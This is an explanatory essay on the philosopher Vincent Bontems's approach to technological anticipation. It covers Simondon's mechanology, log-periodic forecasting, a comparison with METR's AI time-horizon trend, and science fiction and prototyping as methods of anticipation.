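# Vincent Bontems on technological forecasting, anticipation and science fiction

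## Vincent Bontems and the French practice of prospective

Vincent Bontems is a French philosopher of science and technology who studies how technical objects evolve and how people can think ahead about them. He is a research director at the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energies commission, and a professor at Paris-Saclay University. His academic work centres on two French philosophers, Gaston Bachelard, who wrote about how science advances by breaking with its own past, and Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), who wrote about how machines develop. Polytechnique Insights, in its profile *Vincent Bontems*, lists his applied work as the analysis of technological lineages, knowledge management, innovative design and science-fiction prototyping, which means writing or using short fictions about a technology to explore its possible uses, effects and risks.

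Bontems does much of this work close to engineers and managers. He co-directs a master's programme in technology and innovation management at France's National Institute of Nuclear Science and Technology, according to Cairn.info's author page *Vincent Bontems*. He and the Italian scholar Giovanni Carrozzini founded the Atelier Simondon, a research group that the École normale supérieure in Paris hosted from 2008 to 2014. He also ran a seminar on design, creation, innovation and invention with Armand Hatchuel, who holds a chair in design theory at the École des mines. France's Defence Innovation Agency funds his current project, SPREADS, on how risks might evolve through algorithms and data in science.

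Bontems's books follow the same interests. He published *Bachelard* in 2010, and Kotowicz (2011) reviewed it. In 2016 he edited *Gilbert Simondon ou l'invention du futur*, the proceedings of a ten-day meeting at the Cerisy cultural centre in Normandy, and in 2018 a collection on Bachelard and the future of culture. His critical edition of Bachelard's *Le nouvel esprit scientifique* (1934) appeared in 2020, and his book on innovation in 2023. *Scientific Fictions: What If Borges Had Known About AI?* (2025) connects fiction with artificial intelligence, as does an article whose Portuguese title is *A Inteligência Artificial à Luz das Ficções Científicas*.

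### Prospective, forecasts and fiction

Prospective is the French practice of exploring several possible futures to guide present action. The word was already a French adjective when Gaston Berger (1896–1960), a company head who became a philosopher and then a senior civil servant, made it a noun. He set out the first elements of the practice from 1955, while running higher education at the education ministry. Millénaire 3 (2012), a Greater Lyon publication, quotes him as saying that to be prospective is to see "qu'il y a un avenir à faire" (that there is a future to be made). He added that some of that future's main lines are already drawn.

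Berger called prospective an attitude before he called it a method, and by 1958 he had given the attitude five parts: see far, see wide, see deep, take risks, and think of the human being. *Qu'entend-on par « attitude prospective » ?*, by IWEPS, a public research institute in Wallonia, explains each of them. Planners need to see far for the same reason that a car going faster and faster at night on an unknown road needs headlights that reach further and further. Seeing wide means bringing together experts from different fields. Seeing deep is the hardest part for a planner, because it rules out the usual shortcuts. People mostly decide by precedent, by analogy with what others do, or by extending the current trend, and Berger thought all three unreliable in a world that keeps accelerating. Taking risks means questioning received ideas, which people under pressure to act can rarely do. Berger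 therefore separated those who conduct the study from those who act on it, according to the World Futures Studies Federation's *Pourquoi faire de la prospective* (2020). The federation adds that after his death, practitioners turned for a time from these principles to tools and methods.

A forecast is a statement that a given thing will happen by a given time or with a given probability. Forecasters of inflation or tomorrow's weather need a suitable theory and good knowledge of the starting conditions. Prospective developed partly in opposition to the idea that anyone can predict the future, and its practitioners favour long horizons, ruptures and branching paths. IWEPS nonetheless treats the two as complementary in *Prospective, prévision, divination, prophétie… Quelles différences ?*. Forecasts supply trends for scenarios, and scenarios can add alternatives to a model that produces only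 one trajectory. The institute is more critical of *futurologie*, in which a visionary picks one possible future, such as a technological singularity or a general collapse, and presents it as the one that will happen.

The border between prospective and science fiction is thinner. In 2011 an exercise for the European Commission examined 44 weak signals and unlikely events, including first contact with an extraterrestrial intelligence, a market in spare parts for the human body, and a global pandemic. Any of these could open a novel, but the exercise also gave a first estimate of each event's impact and recommendations for public policy. IWEPS, which recounts the case in *La prospective est-elle de la science-fiction ?*, distinguishes the two by their purpose. Prospective serves decisions, so its futures have to be relevant and plausible, and a group of experts and interested parties works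 them out. A story has to work for a reader who knows nothing about how the author wrote it.

"By the end of 2035, at least half of the new cars sold in France will have no steering wheel; probability 20 per cent" is a forecast about driverless cars. When the date comes, someone can count the cars and score it. A prospective study for a city's transport authority might instead describe one future in which shared driverless taxis empty the buses, another in which households buy their own vehicles, move further out and fill the ring road, and a third in which a run of accidents confines the vehicles to motorways. The study need not identify the most likely future. It is useful because it helps the authority decide what to do this year about depots, parking and bus contracts, given that any of the three could happen. A science-fiction writer might follow one passenger whose car, on her insurer's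 orders, will not enter the district where her mother lives. The writer predicts nothing and advises nobody, but a reader may notice a kind of dependence that the transport authority had not thought to include in its scenarios.

In *Gilbert Simondon's Genetic "Mecanology" and the understanding of laws of technical evolution* (2009), Bontems calls a law of technical evolution "a tool for forecasting (prospective) not a rule for prediction". This wording can mislead, because his "forecasting" stands for the French *prospective*, and what he rejects as "prediction" is close to what most English speakers mean by a forecast. He also uses the French word in his introduction to the Cerisy volume, where he writes that to think after Simondon is to turn towards future possibilities in order to transform the potentials of the present, and so to produce "une prospective avertie et audacieuse" (a well-informed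 and bold *prospective*).

Practitioners of prospective took part in the Cerisy meeting, and one contributor, Philippe Durance, compared Simondon's thinking about the future with that of prospective's founders. Bontems's own chapter, by contrast, discussed Simondon's treatment of energy and how poorly it fits with economic prospective. Neither discussion presents Bontems's work as a whole as a form of prospective. That description is a reader's summary, which is consistent with the aim he set out at Cerisy but goes further than his own words.

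### Simondon's engine

An informed and bold prospective is informed by Simondon's way of grouping machines, which ignores what people use them for. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, published in French in 1958, Simondon observes that a steam engine, a petrol engine and a clockwork spring are all engines to the user. Yet a spring engine has more in common with a crossbow than with a steam engine. The motor of a pendulum clock resembles a winch, and an electric clock resembles a doorbell.

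An object's technical scheme is the operating principle that makes it work, whatever its use. A technical lineage is a series of objects that descend from one another by improving the same scheme. Genetic mechanology studies machines through how their lineages arise and develop ("genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes). In *The "mécanologie": a French technological lineage?*, Yohann Guffroy and Bontems trace this science of machines back to a book Jacques Lafitte published in 1932. Bontems (2018) explains in *On the current uses of Simondon's philosophy of technology* that English-speaking readers came to mechanology late because Simondon's main book went so long without a translation.

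A later object in a lineage does not always serve its users better than an earlier one. Simondon points out that a car engine of 1910 tolerated overheating better than one of 1956, and that old engines salvaged from scrapped cars ran reliably in fishing boats. The later engine counts as later because of how its parts work together. In the early engine, each part acts at its moment in the cycle and is then supposed to have no effect on the others. Simondon compares the parts to people who work in turn without knowing one another. He calls such an object abstract, and he uses the term "concretization" for the process by which the parts come to serve several functions and work as one system.

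His example is the cylinder head of an air-cooled engine, the metal cap that closes the space where the fuel burns. Burning gas heats the head and pushes against it. Early builders added thin metal fins to the outside only to shed heat into the passing air. In later engines, the fins also act as ribs that stop the head from bending under the pressure. The two functions help each other. A ribbed head can be thinner than a smooth one of equal stiffness, and heat passes through thin metal faster, so the fins improve cooling both by adding surface and by allowing a thinner wall.

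Simondon insists that this is not a compromise between cooling and strength, but he admits that some conflict remains, because the best position for a stiffening rib is not always the best for airflow. He calls this remaining conflict a residue of abstraction and measures technical progress by how much successive designs reduce it.

Concretization can also make an object's surroundings part of how it works. Bontems describes a turbine by the French engineer Jean Guimbal, who placed the generator inside the water pipe, in an oil-filled casing. A generator that small would melt without unusually good cooling. The oil carries the heat to the casing wall and, because it is under pressure, also keeps the water out. The water that drives the turbine carries the heat away from the casing, and a stronger current removes more heat as well as generating more.

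Simondon's important claim for forecasting is that, although human needs vary endlessly, "the directions of convergence of technical species are finite in number". If so, someone who knows where a machine's parts still interfere with each other knows something about where its next real improvement may come from, without surveying customers. The evidence is limited, because Simondon worked from a small number of families, chiefly engines and electronic tubes. Bontems sees confirmation in the fact that ranking these objects by how concrete they are gives the order in which they appeared, but an analyst who already knows how a series ended can find a criterion to fit it. In the Cerisy volume, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg discusses the theory's limits as well as its merits. He argues for combining it with social constructivism, the view that social groups and their interests help decide which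 designs win.

### Innovation, progress and what there is to predict

Simondon knew that buyers influence how technology develops. In the 1950s, carmakers were removing the hand crank, which let drivers start the engine when the battery failed, and advertising its absence as a sign of a modern car. By Simondon's criteria, the change was a complication, because starting the car now depended entirely on stored electricity. He concluded that the car was a poor place for technical progress because it carried so much social meaning, and that its real advances came from neighbouring fields such as aviation, where safety and weight requirements limit the influence of fashion.

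Research policy uses the word "innovation" for both these kinds of change. In *What does Innovation stand for ?* (2014) Bontems argues that innovation is on the agenda of every science policy "without really being defined". He draws on writers who tried to define or theorize it, from Machiavelli and Francis Bacon to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, to expose weaknesses in the models policymakers rely on. These include the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research and then to products, and the chain-linked model, which adds feedback between the stages. He concludes that innovation serves as a watchword that legitimizes a situation in which "everything changes so that nothing changes".

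*Au nom de l'innovation* (2023) extends the criticism from the word "innovation" to the aims of research. Bontems treats innovation as a promise to speed up technical evolution, control its ends and make it more profitable, and argues that this promise has eclipsed the older idea of progress. Through case studies he tries to separate the pursuits of progress, profit and power, which the word conflates. He asks whether anyone can accelerate the concretization of a lineage at will, and whether every design process can have its goal fixed in advance. Simondon's account gives reason to doubt the first. If a lineage advances when someone resolves a conflict between its parts, a larger budget may pay for more attempts but cannot determine when the solution will come. Bontems also examines how this style of management affects the ethos of researchers. He ends by redefining "technologies d'avenir",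 the technologies of the future that governments like to fund, as innovations that offer less short-lived futures, which makes durability a criterion alongside novelty.

In their report *Sur le régime de création sur-contemporain*, Hatchuel and Bontems (2019) also address the problem of short-lived futures, through what they call the paradox of intensive innovation. Everyone innovates to get beyond the present, but each new break looks dated almost at once, so nobody can say any longer what the present is. The old model, in which long, slow change is followed by a rupture and the rest of culture then catches up, is no longer a usable guide. They replace it with a combination of genetic mechanology and C-K (concept-knowledge) theory, a model of design reasoning. In C-K theory, a concept describes something whose existence current knowledge can neither confirm nor exclude. A designer starts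 from a concept and works out what people would have to learn or build to settle the question.

In the 2009 article, Bontems distinguishes inventions, which reorganise how an object works, from innovations, which modify it to increase its value. He warns that the inventions a theory of lineages might anticipate "are not the same events as innovations". Engine cooling illustrates the difference. Simondon ranked air cooling as more concrete than water cooling with a pump, because an air-cooled engine sheds its heat simply by running, whereas a pump is a separate system that can fail. Carmakers nevertheless settled on water cooling for passenger cars. Simondon's ranking could still be sound as a judgment of concreteness, even though it would have been a poor sales forecast.

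Bontems acknowledges that those terms can look odd. In a 1968 interview, Simondon said the heat engine was superior in some respects to the electric motor because it runs without being connected to a network, and he recalled how useful steam engines had been to the French Resistance at the end of the Second World War. Bontems calls this a strange point of view and sees a dilemma in it, since Simondon offers a law of pure technique while most people want to understand something "not so pure". Predicting which machine will sell still requires evidence about prices, habits and regulation, which the history of a lineage does not contain.

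## Forecasting from the history of technical objects

Bontems's 2009 article on Simondon's mechanology examines whether an engineer who knows the history of a lineage of technical objects can judge when its next major redesign is due and what problem it will solve, even without knowing whether the redesign will sell. His argument implies an order of work, though he doesn't set it out in numbered steps: identifying the technical scheme, tracing the lineage that improves it, looking for regularities in that lineage, and asking what they make it possible to expect.

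### From scheme to expectation

An analyst identifies a scheme by asking how a machine works and whether it can keep working. As Bontems describes it, the first diesel engine mixed fuel and air before compression and was liable to burst. In its successor, the piston compresses only air, which gets hot enough to ignite a fine spray of fuel as it enters. Once the engine was no longer liable to burst, engineers could improve it.

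Tracing the lineage means working forward from such an origin. The path is rarely straight. Designs multiply and most of them die out, but the path looks inevitable in hindsight, when only the survivors are considered. Bontems insists on this point because words like "law" and "lineage" encourage people to see the path as inevitable.

The idea that machines have lineages goes back to Lafitte. The 2009 article lists him among Simondon's main references, but Guffroy and Bontems, in their history of mechanology, report that Simondon learned of Lafitte only in 1968, from Jean Le Moyne, ten years after publishing his own book. If they are right, the two men reached the idea independently, which counts a little in its favour. Mechanologists held their last symposium in Paris in 1976, but later writers kept the notion of lineage and the genetic approach. In the Cerisy volume, Bontems and Vincent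 Minier apply both to a recent machine, the Herschel space observatory.

The article's best example of a regularity comes from a plate in Simondon's book, which shows electronic tubes made between 1924 and 1952. The ebonite base shrinks from one tube to the next and finally vanishes, while the working parts grow until they fill the glass. Someone who saw only the first half of the series could reasonably have guessed that the base would disappear.

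Bontems distinguishes two kinds of change within such a series. Engineers make small adjustments to one part at a time until these stop helping, and then someone reorganises the whole. He finds the same pattern in TRIZ, a method of invention that the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller developed to improve industrial design. Altshuller too held that real advances remove a contradiction between parts instead of finding a compromise. The remaining contradictions therefore suggest where the next big change will come, but not when.

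### The law of relaxation

Simondon thought technical progress had a rhythm, which he called relaxation. Physicists use the word for processes in which something builds up slowly and discharges suddenly, as in some geysers. For Simondon, progress passes between three levels: elements (parts such as magnets or valves), complete machines, and the ensembles of factories and networks in which machines operate. Better elements make new machines possible, those machines form new ensembles, and the ensembles produce elements that nobody could have made before. In his 1958 book, for example, the coal-fired heavy industry of the nineteenth century supplies the steel for pylons and the cement for dams, which then serve the turbines and alternators of the electrical age.

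Technical systems develop in jerks because their parts improve at different speeds. When one component falls behind, it holds back the rest, and the system reaches what Bontems calls saturation. An improvement at another level may relieve this. Electric motors, for example, are far smaller than in the time of Zénobe Gramme, who built early dynamos in the 1870s, largely because magnets have become smaller. Bontems adds that a smaller machine is not necessarily better in Simondon's sense, since its maker may have shrunk it without reorganising anything.

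Mass production assembles objects from standard parts that also fit many other objects, whereas a craftsman made each part for one object. According to Simondon, fashion then has the most influence at the level of the finished product, while technical progress continues in the components below it and the distribution networks above it. An analyst of modern technical lineages may therefore learn more from bearings and power grids than from cars.

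Simondon believed that nothing in nature had this rhythm. A geyser returns to its starting state, whereas a technical crisis leaves new structures behind. Bontems partly disagrees, noting that later research found physical and biological processes that also pass through repeated crises and create new structures, and supplied equations for them.

### Dating the next crisis

Engineers often describe the improvement of a single design as an S-shaped curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the design saturates. Bontems remarks that they do not often back the curve with quantitative data. He nevertheless asks whether a whole succession of such curves might follow a law. The candidate is a log-periodic model, which others had already fitted to earthquake aftershocks, stock market crashes and the succession of particle accelerators from the first cyclotron to the Large Hadron Collider.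 Its basic equation is:

(Tn − Tc) = (T0 − Tc) × g⁻ⁿ

Tn is the date of the event with rank n, where an event is a crisis that ends in an invention or a substitution. T0 is the date of the event from which the count starts, and Tc is the critical time, when the series converges. The scale ratio g measures how quickly the gaps between events shrink. Bontems loosely describes g as a ratio between successive events, but the equation works only if g is the ratio of one interval to the next, as the physicist Laurent Nottale, whose work Bontems draws on, defines it in *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008). If g is greater than 1, events come faster and faster towards Tc. If g is less than 1, they slow down, and if g equals 1, they are evenly spaced and there is no critical time.

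Suppose a lineage had major redesigns in 1900, 1950 and 1990. The intervals are 50 and 40 years, so g is 50/40, or 1.25. The next interval should be 40/1.25, or 32 years, which puts the next redesign in 2022 and the one after that in late 2047. The intervals add up to 250 years in all, so the critical time, Tc, is 2150. Now suppose a historian dates the third redesign to 1992, when the machine went on sale, instead of 1990, when the prototype ran. The ratio falls by less than five per cent, to 50/42, or about 1.19, but the next redesign moves from 2022 to 2027 and the critical time from 2150 to 2212.

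Three events are enough to determine the model, which Nottale presents as an advantage. It is also a weakness, because almost any three dates with unequal gaps will fit exactly, and only a fourth can test the model. The value of g also depends on the choice of events, and Nottale acknowledges that an analyst who counts twice as many will get its square root instead. He expects Tc not to depend on such choices, and reports that it did not in studies of the fossil record.

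Nottale's best-known historical fit runs from the Neolithic to the twentieth century. It uses the median dates of the main economic crises of Western civilization, as listed by the economist Pierre Grou, and gives a g of 1.32 and a critical time of 2080, plus or minus 30 years. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, reproduce the dates and note that their own analysis of different data gave 2052, plus or minus 10 years. That agreement is the best evidence for the model. Calculated from the list, however, the ratio between neighbouring intervals ranges from about 0.9 to 2.6, and the four most recent intervals are 55, 50, 55 and 40 years. The crises clearly accelerate overall, but a constant ratio describes this only on average, as Nottale says of these laws.

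Nottale's forecasts have a mixed record. The model, fitted in 1996, placed the next crisis in 1997–2000, and Nottale counted the market crashes of 1998 and 2000 as support. It placed the following crisis in 2015–2020, a window that includes the pandemic recession only in its final year and misses the banking crisis of 2007–2009. In the same 2008 work, he fitted a related accelerating curve, without the periodic part, to Arctic sea ice. The curve had anticipated the low points of 2007 and 2008, but it also predicted an Arctic completely free of ice by September 2011, when more than four million square kilometres remained.

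Bontems wrote before most of these dates had passed. He accepted log-periodic laws as one of the tools of mechanology, useful for empirical studies "and even for forecasting", and thought Nottale's approach promising. But he treated the laws as probabilistic and thought they predicted only the rhythm of major transformations, not their nature. An analyst would have to go back to Simondon or TRIZ to learn what sort of change to expect. He was also unsure which process the equation describes, since components, machines and whole technological systems all saturate, each at its own pace. Brissaud's *Is the evolution of jazz described by a log periodic law?* (2007), which Bontems cites, describes jazz styles succeeding one another faster and faster until the mid-1950s and then more slowly. It reports a significant fit but ends with the question of whether a historical chronology is predictable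 at all, which is a fair question given that the same model also fits particle accelerators.

### When one lineage replaces another

Bontems says these models apply only to crises within a lineage. In a technological revolution, a new lineage replaces the old one, winning out over several other possible structures that the record of the old lineage does not describe.

Bontems takes his example from electronics. A simple vacuum tube has a heated electrode that gives off electrons and a cold one that collects them, so current can cross in one direction only. In his 1958 book, Simondon called this property asymmetric conductance. He regarded it as a pure scheme, an operating principle that different physical structures can carry out, and observed that a metal point touching a crystal of galena, germanium or silicon has the same property with no vacuum and no heat. Tubes and semiconductors belong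 together under this principle, but Bontems groups objects more strictly and holds that the series from tubes to transistors to microchips has "only a functional unity". He describes the change as "substitution after saturation", a phrase he takes from Smaïl Aït-el-Hadj, a specialist in technological systems.

An analyst in 1945 with complete records of every vacuum tube ever made might have seen improvement slowing down. The analyst would certainly have seen the persistent problem that every tube needs a heater, which consumes power and eventually burns out. A curve fitted to those records could have suggested that tubes were near their limit, but the analyst could not have predicted the transistor from it, because the transistor came out of research on the physics of solids.

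The pure scheme would have given the analyst a place to look, which the curve could not. Radio listeners had used galena crystals as detectors since the early twentieth century, before tubes replaced them. Bontems allows for such a case when he writes that a future invention may revive a line of development that engineers had abandoned. But a crystal that passes current one way does not amplify a signal. Amplification required a way to control the current from a third contact, and nobody built a working transistor until 1947. The scheme narrows the search, but an analyst cannot use it to predict who will succeed or when. Bontems turns to fiction for hypotheses about schemes that nobody has yet tried.

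### Who steers a lineage?

Social constructivists, whose view Feenberg wanted to combine with Simondon's, would object to the whole enterprise. If firms, armies and customers decide which problems deserve attention, any "internal law" is only a neat account, made in hindsight, of the technologies that succeeded. The transistor can be read this way. The American telephone monopoly developed it in its laboratories because it wanted something more dependable than tubes and mechanical relays for its exchanges. Tube heaters that burn out are a nuisance in a living-room radio, but in an exchange with many thousands of switches they are a reason to pay for years of research.

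Simondon's readers have several answers. One is to distinguish finished products from their components. Taste and marketing govern the finished product, but a component has to work in many products, so it doesn't depend on any single group of buyers. This answer works for bearings and transistors but less well for networks, because governments and rival companies fight over standards, and the winning standard determines which components have a market.

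Paul Dumouchel, whom Bontems quotes, offers a better answer. He compares concretization to the spontaneous orders that economists study, and calls it "the result of human actions but not necessarily of human design". On this view, people choose for social reasons, but heat, friction and voltage limit which of their choices can work together. The telephone company could decide to fund a replacement for the vacuum tube, but whether germanium would amplify depended on the material's physical properties.

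The most recent reply is Ningxiang Sun's *Towards an Ecology of Time*, published in *Theory, Culture & Society* in February 2026. Sun, of the University of Edinburgh, thinks scholars have neglected Simondon's genetic method partly because it seems to clash with both social constructivism and Simondon's own theory of individuation, his account of how individual beings come to exist. To resolve this, Sun combines Simondon with two writers on the succession of artefacts: the art historian George Kubler, who treated a series of objects as linked solutions to a changing problem, and the anthropologist Alfred Gell. The resulting "ecology of time" is a method for empirical research that lets a historian study sequences of objects without first settling what drives them. A forecaster does need to know what drives them, because a sequence that social choices have steered so far may change direction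 when different people make the choices.

### An AI trend beside a lineage

The 2009 article predates large language models, so applying its method to them is not Bontems's own comparison. The obvious trend to choose is the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tracked since 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve of success against task length for each AI agent. The horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. A horizon of ten hours does not mean that the model works for ten hours, or that anyone can rely on it for a ten-hour job.

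In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months. That horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, which is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The two figures differ because METR added longer and harder tasks between those dates. An earlier revision had a similar effect. METR (2026) reported in January that a new task set reduced its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

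Others have tested how reliable these estimates are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that allowing for uncertainty in those times changed the doubling times by less than 10 per cent. The slope of the trend therefore seems fairly solid. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on the chart.

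Forecasters have also used the trend to make predictions with dates and probabilities, which allow a clearer test than Nottale's crisis dates ever faced. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. The November estimate of 27 hours is close to the original median, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

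METR's curve nonetheless groups machines by what they do for the user, which Simondon refused to do. Its earliest models date from 2019, and developers have since changed how they train models and what tools they give them. One smooth line may therefore run through several S-shaped curves, much as a chart of computing power would run straight from tubes to transistors. An analyst of lineages would try to separate refinements from reorganisations, and would look for a function that is falling behind. One candidate is work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, is harder to apply to such work than to coding and mathematics, where a computer can check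 the answer and the method has driven gains. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

If mechanology is right, saturation begins where development is uneven in this way, and the next reorganisation should come there. The unevenness might equally be a lag that more of the same training will close. Telling the two apart would require knowing how a model's parts work together, which is hard to see in current systems. The log-periodic formula does not settle which explanation is correct. A steady doubling time corresponds to g = 1, which gives no critical time. A forecaster who noticed the doublings speeding up and fitted a larger g would obtain a date on which task length becomes infinite, but any accelerating series produces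 such a date, including the invented one that ended in 2150.

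## Science fiction as a method of anticipation, and the work with Roland Lehoucq

In a course he gave in 1965–66, Simondon argued that prediction becomes true anticipation only when it includes a sense of what living with the predicted thing would be like. Someone can work out that a thing will happen by extending a curve, without having any such sense, but an image can supply it. A science-fiction writer starts from the direction in which the real world is already moving and carries it further, so that readers grasp the result in advance, in thought and in feeling. Bontems bases much of his 2025 article on AI on this passage, and takes from it the term "scientific fiction" for stories that work this way.

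Simondon added that foreseeing is partly inventing and living, because the person who anticipates is continuing an act already under way. This makes a scientific fiction hard to evaluate. If readers sense where things are heading and change course, the story has succeeded even though the future it describes never happens.

Simondon's work is hard to use for anyone who wants to learn from science fiction, because his 1958 book opens with an attack on the idea of the robot. He wrote that a person who wants to dominate others dreams up an android, hands his own humanity over to it and shelters behind it. He called the robot a purely mythical being and thought people had to get past such myths, which filled the science fiction of the time, to understand real machines.

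Bontems concedes that this makes his own use of fiction bold. He replies that in the later course Simondon described images as taking part in invention, both technical and artistic. The study of how machines develop therefore needs a companion study of how people invent objects, images and ways of organising work. Bontems also cites a 1980 course in which Simondon said Jules Verne's novels had a prophetic quality, described automata that can investigate and learn, and called the belief in endless growth, rather than the robot, a myth.

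The reply shows that Simondon came to think better of fiction, but not how to distinguish a useful image from one like the robot. Bontems sets one condition, that a story must rest on a suitable paradigm even when nobody knows the full technical scheme. By this he presumably means a picture of the technology that is right in outline. The robot fails because it is a picture of a person with nothing inside. But the stories Bontems chooses, by Stanisław Lem and Robert Escarpit, date from the 1960s, so he judges their paradigms with hindsight.

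### Five black ideas

Bachelard had a similar difficulty with images. In 1938 he published a book that treated the images in everyday language as obstacles to science. In another book that year, about fire, he set out to purge the mind of such images but ended up delighting in them. *Les Idées noires de la physique* (Bontems, Lehoucq and Pennor's, 2016) applies both approaches to five things that French physicists call black: the dark sky, the black body, the black hole, dark matter and dark energy. Bontems and Roland Lehoucq, an astrophysicist at the CEA, take turns on each idea, with one explaining the physics and the other exploring the image. Scott Pennor's drew the illustrations.

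In their introduction to the Spanish translation, *Las ideas oscuras de la física*, Bontems and Lehoucq explain what "black" means to a physicist. Modern physicists observe with instruments, and "black" describes whatever those instruments detect poorly or not at all. A black body absorbs all the radiation that reaches it, but it need not look black (the Sun is close to being one). Physicists propose dark matter, a mass that doesn't interact with light, to explain how galaxies move, and dark energy to explain why the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

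The dark night sky is the easiest case. Suppose that stars fill an infinite universe evenly and have always shone. Divide the space around the Earth into shells of equal thickness. A shell twice as far away contains four times as many stars, but each looks four times fainter, so every shell sends the Earth the same amount of light. With infinitely many shells, every line of sight would end on a star and the whole sky would be as bright as the Sun's surface. The sky is dark mainly because the stars have not always shone, so light from the distant shells has not had time to arrive. The expansion of the universe also weakens the light that does arrive.

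Bachelard noticed that people imagine night as a substance that can soak into a pond and stay at the bottom in daylight. Bontems and Lehoucq treat this "nocturnal matter" as the element that all five black images share. It may have influenced the astronomer Heinrich Olbers, who proposed in 1823 that the night sky is dark because some material in space blocks the starlight. His explanation fails because anything that absorbed starlight for ever would heat up until it glowed. But imagination could also help. In his prose poem *Eureka* (1848), Edgar Allan Poe raised the possibility that light from the furthest depths had not yet reached us, though he saw no reason to believe it.

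The 2016 book is about physics, so any lesson for AI is an inference. One such lesson could concern the phrase "black box", which engineers use for neural networks. By the book's reasoning, "black" here describes the limits of the observer's instruments. The image of a sealed container also suggests that there is a secret inside, which is a separate claim.

### What stops a starship

Lehoucq has long used science fiction to teach physics and has presided over the Utopiales science-fiction festival in Nantes since 2012. IMT's *Conference led by Roland Lehoucq* lists the questions he asks about a story: is it possible, how could one explain it, and how can one answer the apparent contradiction? In *Faire de la physique avec Star Wars !*, for instance, he compares the Force with the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light until an experiment in 1887 failed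 to find it.

In the I'MTech interview *When Science Fiction Helps Popularize Science*, Lehoucq mentions two reasons why people cannot do what they see in films. Most fictional feats need more energy or power than humanity has, at least for now, and stories ignore certain physical laws. These two reasons are useful for sorting fictional devices, though he doesn't present them as a formal classification.

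In his slides *Géométrie et voyage interstellaire*, Lehoucq shows how far a starship would have to travel by shrinking the Sun to a marble one centimetre wide. At this scale, the Earth is a speck a metre away, Neptune is at 30 metres, and the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is at 269 kilometres. Light crosses the model at two millimetres per second. Real space probes travel about 20,000 times more slowly than light, so they would take roughly 85,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri.

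A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take a little over 40 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. If it weighed 1,000 tonnes, its kinetic energy would be about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, or some three-quarters of what humanity now uses in a year, before counting the fuel or the energy needed to stop. The difficulty there is the amount of energy. The ships in *Star Wars* face a different obstacle because they cross the galaxy faster than light. The energy needed to accelerate any mass grows without limit as it approaches light speed, so no finite amount would be enough. The description of his 2025 talk *Will we reach for the stars?* says these ships carry people between planets like a bus, and calls the ships in *Avatar* more plausible.

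A planner could use this distinction to decide which technologies to keep watching. If a technology only lacks enough energy, the planner can track the shortfall over the decades, but if it breaks a physical law, there is no reason to keep waiting unless the physics changes. Lehoucq's aim is different. In *Peut-on parler de physique grâce à la fiction ?* (2014), he says he wants to awaken curiosity and critical thinking, and that such questions turn a film's viewer into something like a researcher. He also told I'MTech that broken laws do not change the questions a story raises. A faster-than-light ship is a poor forecast of transport, but a writer who imagines one may still have something to say about governing distant colonies.

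### Writing a prototype and testing a future

Science-fiction prototyping is a method for using stories in organisations. Brian David Johnson, a former chief futurist at Intel, originated it and set out its five steps in a 2011 handbook. A team might, for example, be worried about software that claims to detect lies in conversation. First, the team chooses this technology and builds an ordinary world around it, perhaps a town where every phone runs the app. Second, it writes the moment when the technology begins to matter, such as when a letting agent turns on the app during a call with a woman who wants a flat. Third, it follows the effects on people. The woman stammers, the app marks her as a liar, and she loses the flat. Fourth, she reaches a turning point and must decide whether to train herself to speak in a way the software rates as truthful or to fight the agent's decision. Fifth,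 the team asks what it has learned from the story and what anyone should do about it now.

Johnson told Farsight, a futures magazine, that scenario planning is "bloodless" by comparison. His team's *Quantum Winner*, made for the US Army Cyber Institute, follows three soldiers whose encryption and satellite navigation fail in battle, and it uses the word "quantum" only in its title. At Intel, one of his dark stories upset a colleague so much that they left the meeting. Stories can evidently make engineers feel a risk they had only understood before. But that feeling is not evidence that the risk is likely, and a gripping disaster can draw attention away from a duller, more probable one.

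Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The science fiction science method*, published in *Nature*, propose to supplement stories with measurements by placing present-day participants in controlled simulations of a future technology and recording what they think and do. One of their examples is automated lie detection, which might make people less inhibited about accusing others of lying. An experimenter could give the tool to half the participants and count the accusations in both groups.

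Their best-known work concerns driverless cars in accidents where someone must be hurt. Participants who read descriptions of these accidents thought, as citizens, that cars should save as many lives as possible, but as consumers they preferred cars that put passengers first. The later Moral Machine experiment showed people pairs of outcomes on a screen and collected more than 40 million decisions worldwide. Other researchers have used virtual reality, and robot bosses whose answers came from hidden experimenters.

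Immersion helps with only one of the problems that Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge, which is that people predict their own future reactions badly. The technology may also develop differently than expected, as nanotechnology did after researchers asked the public two decades ago about using it to improve human thinking. And society may change in the meantime, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

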